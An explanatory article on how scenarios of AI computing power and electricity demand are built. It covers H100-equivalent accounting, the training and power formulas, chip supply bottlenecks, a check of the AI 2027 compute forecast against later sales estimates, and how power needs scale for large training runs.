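# Scenario modelling of AI computing power and electricity: how the scenarios are built and how they are presented

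## What an AI compute scenario is and the units it uses

An AI compute scenario describes how much computing power, or "compute", would exist for artificial intelligence if stated conditions held, such as a certain level of spending, a new law, or enough power stations finished in time. Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres, which can hold hundreds of thousands of them. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. A scenario therefore has to cover both chips and electricity, and often money and policy too.

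The same number can appear in quite different kinds of statement. Take an invented company and 10 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of data centres:

- "If the company's spending doubles every year, its capacity reaches 10 GW in 2028." This is a scenario.
- "The company's capacity will probably reach 10 GW in 2028." This is a forecast.
- "We will open 10 GW by 2028," from the company itself. This is an announced schedule.

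If the company has 4 GW at the end of 2028, it has missed its schedule. The forecaster also did badly, although a 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance of this outcome, and only a run of such forecasts would show whether the 70% was accurate. The scenario is harder to judge because it assumed that spending would double every year. If spending did double and capacity still only reached 4 GW, the modeller left something out, perhaps a shortage of electrical transformers. But the result is no evidence against the scenario if spending stayed flat, because the condition wasn't met.

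### Projections, targets and baselines

Climate research also distinguishes scenarios from forecasts. IPCC (2007), the Fourth Assessment Report of the UN's climate science panel, describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods", and forecasts as indicating the outcomes considered most likely. It also requires a scenario to be internally consistent. Critics can therefore find fault with a scenario before the date it describes, for example if it includes two million new chips but no electricity to run them.

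A projection is the result of running a model or a trend forward. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) start from the 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus data centre in March 2025, multiply by 1.6 for each year, and arrive at about two million chips in the leading system of 2030. A multiplication error or a badly measured growth rate would make that projection wrong. Smaller machines in 2030 would not, because the projection only describes what follows if the trend continues. Under the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it "most likely". Writers on AI often use the two terms loosely. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, has "forecast" in its title and "project" in its text.

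A target is an outcome that someone wants. Missing a target does not make it false, but the claim that a given set of steps would reach it can be false. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that models energy systems, builds some of its scenarios backwards from a target such as net zero emissions by 2050. IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) calls these scenarios normative, and calls those that aim at no particular outcome exploratory. Companies also use the word "target" for schedules they have announced. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips and data centres, describes a deal between the AI developer Anthropic and Amazon as "targeting" 1 GW of Amazon's chips online in 2026. This is an announced schedule because it gives a quantity and a date, and anyone can check it when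 the year is over.

A baseline is the scenario without the change under study. To estimate how much capacity a subsidy would add, a government compares a scenario that includes the subsidy with a baseline that leaves it out. Once the subsidy passes, nobody can observe the baseline, so no later measurement can settle whether it was right. Critics can only challenge its assumptions, for instance by pointing out that it already includes half the power stations the subsidy was meant to fund.

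### Counting chips

AI chips vary widely in performance, so modellers convert them into a common unit, usually the Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak arithmetic performance of one H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion matters most when a new generation of chips arrives. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power it shipped doubled.

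Performance here means floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because shorter numbers are less precise but faster to handle. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) with 16-bit numbers and at 1.979e15 with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI defines H100e at 8 bits, whereas Pilz and colleagues do their main analysis at 16, so mixing the two can cause a twofold error. Epoch AI also warns, in the *Methodology* for its data-centre database, that Nvidia normally lists performance "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros, and that this figure must be halved for most uses.

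H100e also measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic, and omits other properties such as how fast it can fetch data from memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A scenario measured in H100e may therefore understate how much AI service a given stock of chips can deliver.

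The number of chips sold in a year also differs from the number in service. To estimate the number in service, a modeller adds each year's sales to the existing stock, allows for a delay before the new chips run, and subtracts retired chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to roughly 20 million H100e. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running at that date, compared with about 12 million if it takes two quarters. The delay has such a large effect because the stock had tripled within the year, so about two thirds of it was less than twelve months old. For the same reason, retirements hardly matter yet, and Epoch AI does not subtract them. They would matter more in any scenario where growth slows.

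Growth rates also depend on what is being measured. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Pilz and colleagues report the same growth rate for the leading individual supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. Neither figure measures how fast the world's total stock of computing power is growing.

### From chips to a training run

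The arithmetic that goes into training one model follows from a short formula:

Training compute = chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the formula gives:

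100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8.64e6 ≈ 3.5e26 FLOP

That is about 16 times the 2.1e25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and slightly below the estimate of 4e26 for xAI's Grok 3. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give both figures. The inputs are uncertain, though. Halving the utilisation halves the result, and switching to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation doubles it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of only 15 to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections.

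Modellers can also start from money. Berg and Ho ask what the United States could train if it spent $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak. Their sum runs:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar × 8.64e6 seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the budget that buys hardware, the 1.3 is the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys, the 0.4 is utilisation, and the final 2 comes from moving to 8-bit numbers. This is a scenario in the strict sense because the result is conditional on the spending, and Berg and Ho write that they are not "predicting that a national project will happen". They also make a second estimate from projected chip sales and get 27 million H100e, which the basic formula converts to about 1.8e29 FLOP over 100 days at 8 bits. That is closer to their headline figure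 of 2e29 than to the 3e29 they print at that step.

Only part of a company's computing power goes to training its next model, so putting its whole fleet of chips into the formula would overestimate that model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.2 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users, and the other half to research and training. Most of that second half didn't go to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024; the rest included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They find shares of 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. These figures cover only three companies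 and measure spending rather than FLOP, but the share is under a quarter at all three.

### From chips to electricity

The second basic formula gives the power that a site needs:

Facility power = chips × watts per chip, server included × PUE

"Server included" matters because a chip sits in a server with processors, memory and networking parts that draw power as well. Berg and Ho use 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment, which people in the industry call IT power: servers, storage and network switches. The difference between the two is mostly cooling. With a PUE of 1.1, the cluster from the training example draws:

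100,000 × 1,275 W × 1.1 ≈ 140 MW

Other modellers would give the same cluster a different figure, mainly because they treat the overheads differently.

| Method | Inputs | Power for 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 1,275 W per chip, PUE 1.1 | 140 MW |
| Pilz and colleagues, scaled down from Colossus | 300 MW for 200,000 chips | 150 MW |
| Epoch AI, large cloud company | 1,275 W, 1.14 for other IT equipment, PUE 1.2 | 174 MW |
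| Epoch AI, other operators | 1,275 W, 1.14 for other IT equipment, PUE 1.4 | 203 MW |

Part of the spread arises because PUE is used in two senses. It usually means an average over time, which Google reports as 1.09 for its data centres in 2025. Epoch AI wants the peak, which is the facility's full power capacity divided by its IT power, and expects it to be slightly higher than the average because cooling needs the most power on hot days. The average is suited to calculating a year's electricity consumption, while the size of a grid connection depends on the peak.

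This formula should not include utilisation, because a chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic can draw far more than 40% of its peak power. It is busy moving data for much of the remaining time. Berg and Ho may have mistakenly multiplied by utilisation, since they list "utilization of 0.4" among the assumptions for their power estimate. They estimate that their 27 million H100e would need 7.4 GW, or about 270 watts each. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 came to roughly 1,100 watts per H100e, based on the 1.9 GW of capacity that the company disclosed. Two years of the 40% annual efficiency gain that Berg and Ho assume would reduce that to about 570 watts, still twice their figure. If they did multiply by 0.4, the site would actually need over 18 GW, and the 8.8 GW of newly planned gas plants they cite would supply less than half of it.

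### Power and energy

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, and energy agencies usually count it in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh. The example cluster would use about 0.34 TWh if it ran at its full 140 MW for 100 days.

The conversion in the other direction gives an average draw. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* has the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, consuming around 945 TWh in 2030 in its main case. Divided by 8,760 hours, that is about 108 GW. Installed capacity has to be larger, for a few reasons:

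- Equipment does not run at full load day and night, but the wiring, cooling and grid connection have to carry the highest hour.
- Operators keep some capacity spare.
- A site that opens in October adds its full capacity to the year-end total and only three months of consumption to the year's energy.

It is uncertain how far capacity exceeds average draw. S&P Global reports the IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024, an average of 47 GW, alongside a global capacity of almost 100 GW. Applied to the 2030 average of 108 GW, the same ratio would give a capacity of nearly 230 GW. But AI sites may run closer to full load than the average data centre. For the supercomputers where Pilz and colleagues had both figures, peak power was about 1.5 times the average during a benchmark test, a ratio that would give about 160 GW in 2030. Headlines that compare the 108 GW with a company's announced gigawatts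 are comparing average draw with capacity.

### Who uses these scenarios

Grid planners need to know how much power data centres might need, and where. Governments use figures on compute to compare their country with others, and sometimes to think through a policy before anyone has adopted it. Berg and Ho, for example, wrote after a US congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. AI forecasters want to know how large future training runs could be and who could afford them. In AI 2027, the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100e by December 2027. On that path, the stock would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million sold.

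Planners in particular turn to scenarios because power stations and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres. A data centre can be running in two to three years, according to the IEA, and xAI built the first Colossus cluster in just over four months. Berg and Ho cite an earlier Epoch estimate of around five years for a power plant above 3 GW. A utility that wants such a plant in 2031 has to commit in 2026, before most of the data centres it would serve have been planned.

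Small disagreements about annual growth become very large over five years. A quantity that doubles every year grows 32-fold in that time, while one that grows 2.5-fold a year grows 98-fold. With only a couple of years of data, nobody can tell these rates apart with much confidence, and a single best guess between them would hide the choice the utility faces. Building for the higher path may leave its customers paying for idle plants if demand follows the lower one. If the utility builds for the lower path and demand follows the higher, new data centres wait for a connection or bring their own generators. Working out the two paths separately lets the utility look for investments that make sense on both and decide which ones can wait until it knows more.

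## Modelling the supply of AI chips

A data centre is of no use to an AI company until there are chips to put in it. A few suppliers make nearly all of those chips, so scenarios of AI compute usually begin with how fast these suppliers can expand. The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how many chips each stage of production could support in a year, and take the lowest figure.
2. Multiply by performance per chip.
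3. Add the result to the chips already in service.
4. Subtract the chips that owners retire.
5. Divide the total among companies.

In April 2025, Romeo Dean worked through all five steps in his compute forecast for AI 2027, giving the numbers for each. The forecast is a good worked example because it can now be compared with sales estimates for 2025 and much of 2026. Dean considers his production figures relatively independent of AI 2027's story about rapid AI progress, so a reader can use them without accepting the story.

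### Three ceilings on production

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. The factory cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. A packaging line then connects the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast enough to keep them supplied with data. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the dies and does most of the packaging, which it calls CoWoS. SK Hynix of South Korea makes about 60% of the HBM.

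A finished chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one sets the total:

Chips made in a year = the lowest of (wafer ceiling, packaging ceiling, HBM ceiling)

If the packaging lines have room for ten million chips, enough wafers for fifteen million would add nothing. Packaging is then the binding constraint.

Wafer supply left the most room for growth in 2023. Dean estimates that TSMC made about 2.5 million wafers that year on N5 and N3, the two manufacturing processes that matter for AI chips. At 28 working H100-sized chips per wafer, that was enough for 70 million chips. AI used about 3% of this capacity, enough for about 2 million chips. If AI chip production doubles four times by 2027, it will need just under half of the 2023 capacity (Dean writes about 40%), or roughly a quarter of the 2027 capacity if TSMC expands these lines by 15% a year. Wafers therefore don't limit production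 before 2028 in his model.

Packaging was much tighter, because AI chips already filled most of TSMC's advanced packaging lines. TSMC had expanded this capacity about 2.5x between 2023 and 2024, and planned to expand it 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expected the company to beat its plan and assumed 2x a year. He then divided by 1.2, because more units fail when packaging newer chips and TSMC has to convert lines to meet new requirements. This gives about 1.67x a year, which he rounded to 1.65x.

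His HBM estimate is almost identical. SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6x a year, and Dean assumed that output would grow 2x. He again divided by 1.2, this time because manufacturers were moving from stacks of eight memory chips to stacks of twelve and sixteen. Packaging and HBM therefore both grow 1.65x a year, and the model doesn't show which of them limits chip supply.

The 2 and the 1.2 are both judgement calls, and together they give almost the same result as using TSMC's planned 1.6x directly. If Dean had divided the planned 1.6x by 1.2, production would have grown only 1.33x a year, and output in 2027 would have been about half as large. It is also unclear whether the discount should be applied to a supplier's own plan, since a plan counted in finished units would already allow for failures.

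### Performance per chip

New AI chips are faster partly because they contain more silicon. By Dean's figures, Nvidia's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor, the H100, and has twice the silicon. He projected that the R200, from the following Rubin generation, would be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon.

Dean measures production in H100-sized pieces of silicon, so a B200 already counts as two. Multiplying production by the R200's full sixfold gain over the H100 would count the extra silicon twice, so he divides the gain by the R200's relative size: 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 over three years, or about 1.35x a year. This matches the historical trend. The sixfold figure is rather generous, though. Dean attributes the R200's gain over the B200 to 1.2x more silicon, 1.7x from a newer manufacturing process and 1.1x from everything else. These multiply to 2.24 instead of the 2.4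 he uses, and would make the R200 only 5.6 times as fast as an H100.

Growth in computing power made per year is then:

1.65 (silicon) × 1.35 (performance per unit of silicon) ≈ 2.25x

One input comes from the AI 2027 story. Dean raises average performance per unit of silicon in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, because he expects AI systems to help companies design specialised chips by then. With 25 million H100-sized units, this raises his estimate of that year's production from 55 million to 60 million H100e. A reader who finds the story far-fetched can use the 55 million figure instead.

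### From a year's production to the stock

The full path looks like this:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon made (H100-sized units) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per unit (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power made (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The third row is the product of the top two, apart from rounding. To calculate the stock, Dean assumes that 2 million H100e existed before 2023 and that a chip lasts about four years. The stock at the end of 2027 therefore consists of the 101 million H100e produced from 2024 to 2027 (5 + 11 + 25 + 60). For 2026, the same method gives 43 million, but Dean lists 40 million.

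The choice of a four-year lifetime makes little difference to this path. With a three-year lifetime, the 5 million H100e from 2024 would drop out as well, but the stock would still be 96 million. Epoch AI also found that older chips matter less as the total grows, using an older data series for Nvidia, whose total computing power had grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. In that series, older generations tend to make up less than half of the total around four years after their introduction, even if nobody switches them off.

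### Dividing the stock among companies

Companies that own chips often rent them to others. Microsoft's chips, for example, run OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A modeller who adds OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's therefore counts many chips twice. Dean avoids this by dividing the whole stock among owners and, separately, among users.

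Dean bases his estimates for owners on what companies said they would spend. Microsoft announced $80 billion for AI in 2025. Dean assumes that 70% of this, or $56 billion, goes to servers, which is enough to buy 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each. The same method gives 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI.

These purchases add up to 9.7 million H100e, or 88% of the 11 million that Dean's supply model gives for the whole industry's production in 2025. He estimates that the same five companies bought 65% of production in 2024. If their share had stayed at 65%, the spending figures would imply total production of about 15 million in 2025, considerably more than in the supply model. Dean doesn't reconcile the two totals.

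For users, the important figure is the share of the leading AI company, which Dean takes to be OpenAI for the purpose of illustration. Its share of the world's stock rises about 1.5x a year, from roughly 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20% at the end of 2027. The two growth rates multiply:

2.25 (world stock) × 1.5 (company's share) ≈ 3.4x a year

Starting from 460,000 H100e, three years at 3.4x bring the company to about 18 million. At 2.25x it would have reached only 5 million.

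However, a share can't keep growing 1.5x a year for long. From 18% at the end of 2027, it would pass 90% four years later. Epoch AI gives a similar example: if two companies with 20% of the world's AI compute quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. Once their share is that high, the leading companies' compute can grow little faster than chip production, so a scenario that extends the 3.4x growth into the 2030s would need a very different supply model.

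Dean projected that the leading company would be using 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, around the end of 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI. The projection for xAI was much too high. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 alone, but Epoch AI estimates that it was using only 600,000 to 700,000 in total at the end of the year.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, as Dean expected. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. But Dean expected Google's share to fall from 21% to 18% by 2027, and it was still around a quarter at the end of 2025.

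### Epoch AI's range

Dean gives each growth rate as a single number. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) had modelled the same supply chain with ranges, to estimate whether suppliers could make enough chips for a training run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030. It also named packaging and HBM as the main constraints.

Epoch AI's study uses a range of 30 to 100% a year for growth in chip production, based on the range of TSMC's recent packaging expansions. TSMC had forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year. Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips would grow about 35%, since part of the extra revenue would come from higher prices. A more optimistic forecast from the chip designer AMD implied about 60%.

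The study works down from the world's chip production to a single training run. It assumes that AI gets about 20% of TSMC's most advanced wafers, that one company holds 10 to 40% of the AI chips, that about 80% of those are available for training, and that a run lasts two to nine months. The median estimate for one run is 100 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The median would allow 9e29 FLOP.

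Dean's forecast is also 100 million H100s, but it covers the whole world's stock in December 2027, whereas Epoch AI's figure is the number one developer could devote to a single training run in 2030. Confusing the two could lead to an error of a factor of five or more.

Much of the twentyfold range comes from the growth rate. Over six years, 30% annual growth multiplies production by about 5, and 100% multiplies it by 64. A range this wide reflects how little anyone knew in 2024, but almost any outcome would fall inside it. Dean's point estimates are easier to prove wrong, so checking them is more informative.

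It is also possible to put Epoch AI's limits into Dean's model and keep everything else the same:

| Yearly growth in silicon | Made in 2025 | Made in 2026 | Made in 2027 | Stock, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Epoch AI's lower limit) | 9M | 15M | 29M | 58M |
| 1.65x (Dean) | 11M | 25M | 59M | 100M |
| 2x (Epoch AI's upper limit) | 13M | 36M | 106M | 160M |

The upper limit happens to equal Dean's growth rate for packaging before he divides it by 1.2. That discount alone accounts for the difference between stocks of 160 million and 100 million H100e.

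### Estimating what chipmakers sold

Chipmakers don't consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, it uses what the company tells investors to split each quarter's revenue among chip types, then divides each amount by the chip's estimated price. Most of the resulting 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

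Epoch AI also revises its figures. Its *Changelog* records a bug that had applied too high a price to Nvidia's chips for 2024 and 2025, which made the count too low. The figures for Amazon's chips are the least certain. In January 2026, Epoch AI put Amazon at 388,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2025, whereas a later ranking, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, gives 221,000.

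Before comparing these estimates with Dean's, three differences need checking:

- **Number format.** Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits. Dean multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which gives the H100 about 15,800 (in trillions) at either 8 or 16 bits. The two methods agree for any chip that doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long. Dean counts a B200 as 2.5 H100e, and Epoch AI as 2.53. No correction is needed as long as both totals stay in H100e. Converting them to FLOP would bring the twofold difference back.
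- **Sales and stock.** Dean adds chips to the stock in the year of production, with no delay for installation. The right comparison for his stock is therefore everything sold to date, and not the smaller number already running.
- **Coverage.** Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and before 2024 only from the first two. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, although these are few.

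### How the forecast compares

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 5.3 million H100e for 2024 and 9.7 million for the first nine months of 2025. Voronoi gives about 4.5 million for the last quarter, which brings the 2025 total to roughly 14 million. The increase from 2024 agrees with Epoch AI's May 2026 statement that new computing power had grown 2.7x in a year.

The only figure for 2026 is the growth rate of about 2.5x a year from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales grow at that rate throughout 2026, they will total about 35 million H100 equivalents.

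| H100e | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI and Voronoi |
|---|---|---|
| Made or sold in 2024 | 5M | 5.3M |
| Made or sold in 2025 | 11M | about 14M |
| Made or sold in 2026 | 25M | about 35M, if 2.5x growth holds |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5M | about 7M |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18M | about 20M |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40M | about 55M, if 2.5x growth holds |

The figures for 2026 are an extrapolation and could be too high. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Still, growth would have to slow to 1.75x in 2026 for sales to be as low as Dean's 25 million. Shipments of Google's chips grew much faster than that in the third quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them, up from 0.8 million a year earlier.

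Such growth rates depend on the period chosen. An earlier Epoch AI fit to data from 2022 onward gave 3.3x a year. That period included 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Applying 3.3x to 2026 would give 47 million H100e instead of 35 million.

Dean's estimate of the chip stock at the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low because two errors offset each other. He started from 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and Google in 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million. Chips from before 2022 and from other companies would close some of this gap. He then projected that the stock would grow 2.1x in 2025, but it roughly tripled. By the end of 2026, the high starting point no longer makes up for the slow growth.

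### Which assumptions held

Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that packaging and HBM, not logic dies, had limited AI chip production in 2025, which supports Dean's account of the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced capacity for logic dies, HBM and packaging goes into AI chips each quarter. If AI chips use nearly all the capacity for one input, that input is probably limiting production.

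His starting point for production was also close to Epoch AI's estimates. He assumed that 5 million H100e were made in 2024, about 60% of them by Nvidia, whereas Epoch AI estimates 5.3 million and 63%.

The growth rate of 1.65x for silicon was too low. If performance per unit of silicon improved by 1.35x in 2025, as Dean assumed, then sales growth of 2.7x means that the amount of silicon doubled. This matches his growth rate for packaging before the discount for difficulty. Actual sales have stayed close to the 2x path in the earlier table, with 14 million H100e against the path's 13 million in 2025, and perhaps 35 million against 36 million in 2026. The newer chips could still have been hard to package if TSMC expanded by more than 2x and lost some of the gain to the difficulties Dean expected.

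The assumption about performance is harder to judge, because chips improve in jumps. Dean expected Rubin to enter mass production in late 2026. Nvidia has begun to ship it but, according to Epoch AI, had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Until then Nvidia was mostly selling the B200 and the similar B300, which provide about 1.26 times the H100's performance per unit of silicon. Dean assumes an average of 1.64 times for 2026. The actual average is likely to be lower. If so, silicon must have grown even faster than 2x to produce the sales that Epoch AI estimates.

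Higher spending probably explains much of the difference. Dean assumes that the world spends $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected annualised spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion within the year. Suppliers who see demand arrive a year early have good reason to build more packaging and memory lines than planned. Dean's model therefore did better as a scenario than the raw comparison suggests, because its spending assumption turned out to be too low.

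### Why lithography becomes the limit

AI chip production has doubled every year partly because suppliers moved capacity from other products. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024 came from production lines that had made ordinary computer memory. TSMC had even more room to shift wafers to AI chips, which used 3% of its wafers in 2023. A single customer can use most of the wafers made on one process, as Apple did in 2023 with around 90% of TSMC's N3 wafers.

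This kind of growth ends when there is little wafer capacity left to take. AI chip production can then grow only as fast as wafer production, apart from improvements in the chips themselves. Making more wafers requires new factories and more lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most complex tools in the industry.

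Wafer capacity has grown slowly. Epoch AI found that TSMC's capacity rose about 8% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its investment rose 15% a year. It estimated that even if investment grew 50% a year, capacity would grow by only 27%. Dean likewise expected growth in the number of chips to fall from 1.65x to around 1.25x a year after 2027.

His model also allows a rough estimate of when the limit would arrive. If the capacity of TSMC's N5 and N3 lines grows 15% a year, they could make about 122 million H100-sized chips in 2027, and Dean's 25 million would take a fifth of that capacity. If the number of AI chips then kept growing 1.65x a year, they would need 86% of it in 2031. On the 2x path, which sales have followed more closely, AI chips would need over a third of the capacity in 2027 and more than all of it in 2029. Growth would have to slow before AI chips needed all the capacity, because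 phone and computer makers would not give up their entire share.

The scenario Europe 2031, which builds on Dean's forecast, assumes that there will be about 700 EUV machines by 2031, based on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If these machines made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could produce enough chips to draw at most 780 to 870 GW. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW in 2031. AI chips would therefore take about 40% or more of the machines' capacity over those years, not counting replacements for old chips.

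On this path, annual growth in AI compute falls from about 2.2x to 1.25x by 2031. In Europe 2031, this is growth in the world's total AI compute, measured in gigawatts, whereas Dean's 1.25x is growth in the number of chips made per year. If chips still improve by 1.35x, Dean's figure implies that the computing power made per year would grow 1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 1.7x.

The evidence for the lithography limit is much weaker than for the limits on packaging and HBM. The figure for EUV output comes from one researcher's estimate, and logic dies were not yet the bottleneck in 2025. The limit also depends on how much of the world's wafer capacity other industries will give up, and at what price.

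In a slowdown, a larger share of each year's production would also go to replacing old chips. With a four-year lifetime and production growing 2.25x a year, the chips retired each year have only 4% of the computing power of the new ones. That figure rises to 12% if production grows 1.7x a year, and to 41% if it grows 1.25x.

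## Modelling electricity demand and supply

Modellers who want to know how much electricity AI will need can start in three places:

- One training run. They take the power of a known run and scale it up to the larger runs they expect.
- The chip stock. They multiply the number of chips by the watts that each one needs.
- The economy. They estimate how much AI computing people will buy as incomes and prices change, and convert that into electricity.

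The results are not interchangeable. The training-run method gives the power one company needs for its largest training run, the chip method covers every company, and the economic method usually gives a country's energy use over a year.

### Scaling up a training run

Epoch AI's 2024 study of chip supply also estimated the power for a training run in 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, with servers and cooling included, the cluster needed about 27 MW. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama. The study expected power to grow much less, for three reasons:

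- Chips had been doing 1.28 times as much arithmetic per watt each year, which makes about 4x by 2030.
- A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would save another 2x.
- Runs had been getting 20% longer each year, or about 3x by 2030. A longer run needs fewer chips at once.

The sum is then:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. Spreading training over more days reduces the power a run needs but not the energy it uses. Llama took 72 days to train. The 2030 run would take three times as long, 216 days, and use about 29 TWh. If it were completed in 72 days, it would use the same energy but need 17 GW.

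The calculation also assumes the same utilisation as Llama's training run, which used 4e25 FLOP over 72 days on 16,000 H100s, or about 40% of their peak performance. If the much larger cluster of 2030 reached only 30%, it would need a third more chips, and the power estimate would rise to 7.5 GW.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) applies the same method to yearly growth rates. Epoch AI wrote this paper for EPRI, a US research organisation for the electricity industry. Its formula is:

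Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

| | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Computing per watt | 26 to 40% | 33 to 52% |
| Run length | 26 to 50% | 10 to 20% |

The 33% for efficiency is the average of two historical estimates, and the 52% adds a switch to 8-bit training over five years. The paper projects that run length will grow more slowly because many runs already last around 100 days. A company that trains for much longer than a year risks losing to a competitor who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, and finishes at the same time. Earlier work by Epoch AI put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months.

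The middle of the assumed ranges gives growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6x a year. To get a range, the paper uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the three inputs. The 10th percentile is 2.2x a year and the 90th is 2.9x. By 2030, the largest training run would need between 4 and 16 GW.

The range is this wide because growth compounds. Growing 2.2x a year multiplies power by about 52 over five years, while growing 2.9x a year multiplies it by about 205. Most of the uncertainty comes from training compute, which accounts for about four fifths of the variance if all three input ranges are treated as 90% intervals. That assumption reproduces the published growth rates.

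The published range of 4 to 16 GW doesn't include uncertainty about the starting point. The paper gives a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but the range fits the 80 MW that its trend line shows for that date. Growth from 100 MW would give 5 to 21 GW. The largest actual run, for Grok 3, used a cluster of about 150 MW, and growth from there would give 8 to 31 GW. Epoch AI had a statistical reason to prefer the trend line, since a single record run can be an outlier, but this choice nearly halves the result compared with starting from Grok 3.

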